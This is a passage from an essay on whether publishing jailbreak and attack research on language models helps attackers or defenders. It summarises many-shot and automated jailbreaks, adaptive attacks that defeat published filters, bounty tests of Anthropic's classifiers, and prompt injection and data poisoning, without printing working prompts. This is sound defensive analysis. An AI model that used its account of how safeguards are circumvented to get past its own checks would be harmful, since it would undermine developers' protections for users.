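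Attackers who couldn't program used to need someone more skilled to write their tools. Now an agent can write and run the code, so a paper that describes a flaw without including code may be almost as useful to them as a finished exploit. In the opening model, this raises *u2*, the newcomers' chance of success, even though the publication is the same.

Such changes will probably continue. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. An author whose argument relies on attackers lacking skill should say which models the argument assumes.

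### What limits real attackers

The people in these trials were volunteers, and there is much less evidence about criminals. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that companies and threat analysts build a shared database linking misuse of AI to attacks, which suggests that nobody has a good one yet. There is indirect evidence from software, where attackers use only a percent or two of published flaws. For most flaws, then, they must lack something other than knowledge, perhaps time, a worthwhile target or a reason to bother. Publishing flaws is still risky, because attackers may need only one convenient flaw.

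The practice systems in RAND's challenges also weren't actively defended. Real attackers have to avoid detection and deal with people repairing the system, and Sperisen and colleagues caution that AI may be helping those people too. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sides by asking AI agents both to exploit and to repair the same flaws. It used five software environments without published solutions, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents scored higher on repair in two environments and on attack in three.

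Repairs were also less secure than they first appeared. In 92 of 524 test intervals, about 18%, another exploit worked after the original had stopped working. The two kinds of score use different criteria, and the researchers chose environments they knew well, so three to two is not a general estimate of which side AI helps. The study also measured what agents do alone, not how much they help people.

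The researchers came close to testing the value of knowledge itself when they gave some agents a hint about where in the code to look. In an experiment with GPT-6 Sol, the hint improved one of nine matched repairs and left the other eight unchanged. It improved one of seven matched attacks, made two worse and left four unchanged. This is much too little data to show which side benefits more. With several hundred pairs, the same method could show whether a hint helps agents repair a flaw more than it helps them exploit it.

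### Testing the paper itself

These trials varied access to a model, so none of them tested the effect of a publication. One task in the study by Zhang and colleagues came closer. Both groups received the published paper behind a virology problem, but only one group could use AI. The researchers suspected that giving everyone this key resource reduced the measured effect of AI. A trial of the bottleneck argument for an attack paper would instead give everyone the same AI tools and compare people with and without the paper.

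Researchers could randomly give one group of volunteers a full jailbreak paper, another a summary with the details removed, and a third nothing. Everyone would try to make a model break a harmless rule, such as keeping a made-up password secret. Comparing the first group with the third would measure the uplift from full publication, and comparing it with the second would measure how much of that uplift withholding the details prevents. The UK institute's test, in which engineers tried to rebuild an attack from the public paper, had only the second group. Including people with different levels of skill would show who gains most. A fourth group could get the best jailbreak already in circulation.

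Such a trial would need to be fairly large. If 5% of people succeed with nothing to read and 15% succeed with the paper, about 140 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the paper raised success only to 10%, each group would need about 430 people. Amazon's trial shows that recruiting several hundred people is possible, and AI agents could replace some of them at much lower cost. Researchers would have to repeat the trial as models improve, since a result from January may no longer hold in April.

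To test the claim about access to training data, a developer could put harmless, uniquely marked pages on ordinary websites and count how many reach its next training set. If nearly all do, access isn't the obstacle that Anthropic described. Developers could also search dated copies of the web for suspicious text from before and after October 2025, to see whether the news prompted more attempts.

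Experts' intuitions are a poor substitute for such tests. Before they learned the results of the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Even a precise measurement of uplift would still have to be converted into an estimate of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. A trial of a jailbreak paper would need a similar adjustment, because getting an answer from a chatbot is only an attacker's first step.

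## Can the defenders of AI models use the warning?

An attack paper helps defenders only if they can do something about the attack. With ordinary software, they usually can. A program is a list of instructions, so a programmer who hears of a flaw can find the faulty lines, rewrite them and check that the attack no longer works. Customers who install the update no longer have the bug.

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together. Nobody can yet pick out the ones that let a jailbreak succeed, so the maker can't correct them the way a programmer corrects a faulty line of code. The maker can instead train the model to refuse examples of the attack, or add a filter that recognises them. Both methods work best on inputs that resemble the examples, so an attacker can often get around them by writing something different. Defenders may therefore have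 no lasting fix even when they get plenty of warning.

### Exploits and vulnerabilities

In 2023, researchers who had got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data used two terms from computer security to explain the problem. A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could attack, and an exploit is one way of attacking it. Suppose a website lets visitors enter database commands in a form. A firewall that rejects forms containing one dangerous command stops that exploit, but other commands still get through until somebody rewrites the site's code.

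The exploit against ChatGPT was an odd but simple request, and OpenAI could easily screen out such requests or train the model to refuse them. The underlying vulnerability was that the model had memorised a lot of its training data and that unusual inputs could make it stop behaving like a chatbot. The researchers thought this would be much harder to fix, and warned that different exploits might reach the same data.

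The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. Waiting probably did little harm, because they knew of nobody else who had noticed the problem, even though OpenAI had said that a hundred million people used ChatGPT each week. Ninety days is ample time to block one kind of request, but probably not to train a replacement model that memorises less. When researchers delay publishing an attack on a model, they are usually giving the maker time only to block the exploit, because no realistic embargo is long enough to fix the vulnerability.

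### Two well-known attacks, years later

By the time Anthropic published the many-shot jailbreaking attack in April 2024, it had found that screening inputs worked much better against the attack than retraining the model. It expected that variations might get past the screening. Limiting the length of inputs would have prevented the attack entirely, but users would have lost a valuable feature.

Later research suggests that the vulnerability remained after the original exploit stopped working. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that a model's weakness to many-shot attacks depends mainly on input length, not on the details of the attack. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a more promising kind of retraining, but its authors tested it on a small open-weight model that accepts much shorter inputs than leading models. They couldn't rule out that longer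 attacks would still succeed.

In November 2026, *For Research Purpose Only* reported that the attack never succeeded on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI's filters rejected the prompts before they reached the model. The filters protect everyone who uses the model through OpenAI, but the result doesn't show whether the model itself would have resisted. After two and a half years, the defence that stopped the attack was still a form of screening. The paper also tested a newer attack of its own. After its authors had disclosed that attack and OpenAI had updated its models, it worked considerably less well but still succeeded 36% to 38% of the time, according to two automated judges.

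The automated attack from 2023 has a similar history. Zou and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness, and they were pessimistic about filters. They wrote that detectors placed in front of image recognition models had "universally failed" because an attacker could fool the detector and the model together.

Their prediction that the published examples would stop working seems to have been right. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the GPT and Llama families and found that the methods generally succeed less often on newer models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, also reports a large improvement in models from 2025, though some attacks spread over several messages still succeeded more than half the time.

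*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that old, fixed ways of disguising a harmful request hardly worked any more on three recent Claude models, but an automated search that kept adjusting its prompts succeeded about 10% to 12% of the time. Single persuasive prompts succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 but 9.5% of the time on its successor, Fable 5.1, so an improvement in one model may not carry over to the next.

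None of these retests shows how much of the improvement came from publication. Over the same years, companies also learned from private reports and their own testing.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Attack papers often prompt other researchers to propose defences, but these may not stop attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 such defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the defences were filters, and the most resistant of these still let 71% of attacks through. On a selected set of tests, automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time.

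The number of defences that follow an attack paper is therefore a poor measure of *r*, the share of harm that new defences prevent. A defence can stop every example in the original paper and do almost nothing against an attacker who knows about it. Nasr and colleagues say they published because companies that don't know a defence is weak will install it and trust it.

The results don't show how many real attackers would succeed, because the researchers assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and tested whether anyone could break a defence, not how much work it would take. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters a useful but limited part of a defence, because filters can stop opportunists.

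### How much work Anthropic's classifiers cause

Anthropic has measured the effort more directly. Its Constitutional Classifiers are safeguards trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten questions about weapons of mass destruction with a single jailbreak. The 183 active participants submitted 113 reports, and no jailbreak got detailed enough answers to all ten questions. But the prototype would have refused almost half of ordinary users' requests, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

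Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company then built a more practical version and invited the public to attack it for a week. The system held for five days, after which four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The task was easier than a real attack because the organisers graded answers automatically and left the classifiers unchanged all week. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives its running costs.

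| System | Estimated hours of testing | Universal jailbreaks found | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | over 3,000 | 0 | about 44% | too high for practical use |
| Public version, February 2025 | about 3,700 | 1 | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% |
| Successor, January 2026 | about 1,700 | 0 | 0.05% | about 1% |

The successor is clearly cheaper, but the evidence that it is harder to beat is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older design. If the flaw rate had not changed, they would have found 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, though this took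 considerable effort and automated tools.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, reports that the company's latest classifier stopped most of the jailbreaks tested. But the UK institute's attack, the strongest known, still got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time on three Claude models. The institute had said that no patch would remove this attack. The test used only 25 harmful requests and did not include account monitoring, which might catch an attack that takes so many attempts to prepare.

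Sharma and colleagues also found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, so this protection inconveniences scientists more than most people. The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the progress. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison of the designs, the older one refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like reduction was about a third.

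### What published attacks contributed

Public research on attacks helped build these classifiers. Sharma and colleagues rewrote training examples in the style of known jailbreaks and gave a language model descriptions of known techniques so it could invent more attacks for training. They also tested the classifiers on attacks taken partly from the literature, including many-shot jailbreaking. Training on more kinds of rewriting generally produced better classifiers, so a varied literature probably helped.

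The classifiers also stopped over 95% of attacks that used techniques left out of their training, compared with 14% for the model alone. These attacks were fixed in advance, however, and Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading such tests can be. The results from the paid testers are more reassuring, because the testers could adapt their attacks. None of their successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking or other well-known universal methods.

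Anthropic found two broad weaknesses in the first design through its own further testing, and these led to the successor. Government institutes and the research group FAR.AI also tested various versions. The company drew on published research for a general defence, but learned what to repair next from private testing. This is another reason to publish the idea behind an attack but not the working prompts, which a company can generate itself.

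### What a defence is worth if attackers can beat it

Blocking a published prompt may only undo the harm that publication caused. Suppose ten attackers have a working jailbreak and can adapt it, and a paper gives it to 90 more who can only copy it. Without a block, all 100 succeed. If the model's maker blocks the published prompt, the 90 fail, but the ten write a new version and still succeed. The block prevents 90% of the attacks, but those attackers got the jailbreak from the paper, so the number of successful attacks is the same as if it had never been published.

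Blocking copies helps more when the jailbreak already circulates on forums, because many of the people who had it before the paper also could only copy it. Publishing a new jailbreak reduces harm only if the defences it prompts also stop some of the ten.

Anthropic's results suggest that a good defence can at least slow such people down. In tests of the older design, testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks they found. That would deter someone who is merely curious, but hardly a determined group.

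Partial protection can still matter if an attacker needs many correct answers. The most successful tester of the prototype got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step of a ten-step process had an independent 60% chance of a full answer, an attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. In reality, the steps are not independent, and an attacker can look elsewhere for missing answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest a more elaborate calculation of this kind, but only as an illustration.

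Complicated jailbreaks also tend to make a model's answers worse, which has helped defenders. Of two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues examined, one cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and the other cut it to 49%. But this benefit is disappearing as models improve. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33% of its performance to jailbreaks, but Opus 4.6 lost less than 8% when it reasoned at length.

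Some defences work by making jailbreaks take a long time to find, but an attacker who copies a working prompt from a paper skips that search. The better the classifiers, the more useful such a prompt is to an attacker until the company blocks it.

### A few companies and many scattered users

The company that runs a hosted model can change its filters centrally, probably within hours for a simple block, and every customer gets the change at once. Anthropic has described how it could respond quickly by investigating users who repeatedly set off its classifiers and updating the classifiers when it discovers a weakness, but it did not say how long repairs take. There are only a few such companies, so a researcher can report an attack to all of them privately. If they read the reports, publication adds little to what they can do.

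Defenders don't all use warnings equally well. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four companies that make these models could all read the same attack papers, so access to the literature can't explain the difference. Another attack paper may do little for a company that has not acted on the earlier ones, but customers can use a public comparison to choose a safer model.

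Businesses that run their own copies of open-weight models are much harder to reach. A model's maker may not know who they are, and it can't recall or update what they downloaded. It can release a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* points out that anyone with a copy can also undo its safety training. So no warning protects the public from someone who misuses a private copy. A jailbreak paper also gives that person little, because retraining the copy removes its refusals more thoroughly than any prompt.

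People who offer an open-weight chatbot to customers could use the warning, since they can add a filter or choose a different model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests that many of them would still need to. It tested eight open-weight models, and known jailbreaks raised their average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. For the three smallest models the increase was about 21 percentage points, which accounts for almost all of the average rise. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion about size. But a business without expensive hardware is most likely to run a small model, and publishing these attacks had evidently not made the small models safe.

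### Which warnings people can act on

The value of a warning depends on what defenders can change and on how many of them need to hear it.

| Type of attack | What defenders can do | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Block the known input quickly and make new ones harder to find | The company, and rivals whose models share the weakness |
| Jailbreak of an open-weight model | Filter requests to a public service, but do nothing about private copies | Businesses that run the model for others |
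| Attack on a widely used defence | Add other protections or stop relying on it | Everyone who uses it or might choose it |
| Prompt injection | Limit what the system can read and do without approval | Everyone who builds products on the model |
| Training-data extraction | Block the request, and keep private text out of the next model | The maker, and anyone who trains on private data |
| Data poisoning | Check the data before the next training run | Everyone who trains on public text |

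In the last four rows, defenders can protect themselves without waiting for a fix, by changing something other than the model, such as its permissions, its training data or the decision to use it at all. There are also too many of these defenders for a researcher to contact privately, so the case for publishing is strongest here. It is weakest for a jailbreak of a single hosted model, where one company can make nearly all the changes, most of which are filters.

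### Measuring how long fixes last

Companies could settle much of this by recording three dates for every reported attack: when the report arrived, when the original input stopped working, and when skilled testers could no longer find a variant in, say, 40 hours. If a company blocks an input in two days but a tester finds a variant that afternoon, it has stopped one exploit but hasn't fixed the vulnerability. The company would also have to repeat the test on each new model, since persuasion that failed on Fable 5 worked on Fable 5.1. Companies could publish totals for each type of attack without revealing anything useful to attackers.

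The same records would help separate the effect of publication from that of a private report. If most lasting fixes arrive during the embargo, they are probably due to the private report, but if they arrive only after outside researchers have read the paper and proposed better defences, they are due more to publication. Researchers sometimes warn one company and leave others to learn of an attack from the paper. Comparing those companies would also help, though they may differ in other ways.

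Outsiders can do part of this by testing the same 50 published attacks, along with fresh variants, on every major release. Only a company can measure how much the literature contributed to its defences. Anthropic could train one set of classifiers with published jailbreaks and another without them, have paid testers attack both, and compare how many hours the testers take to break each one.
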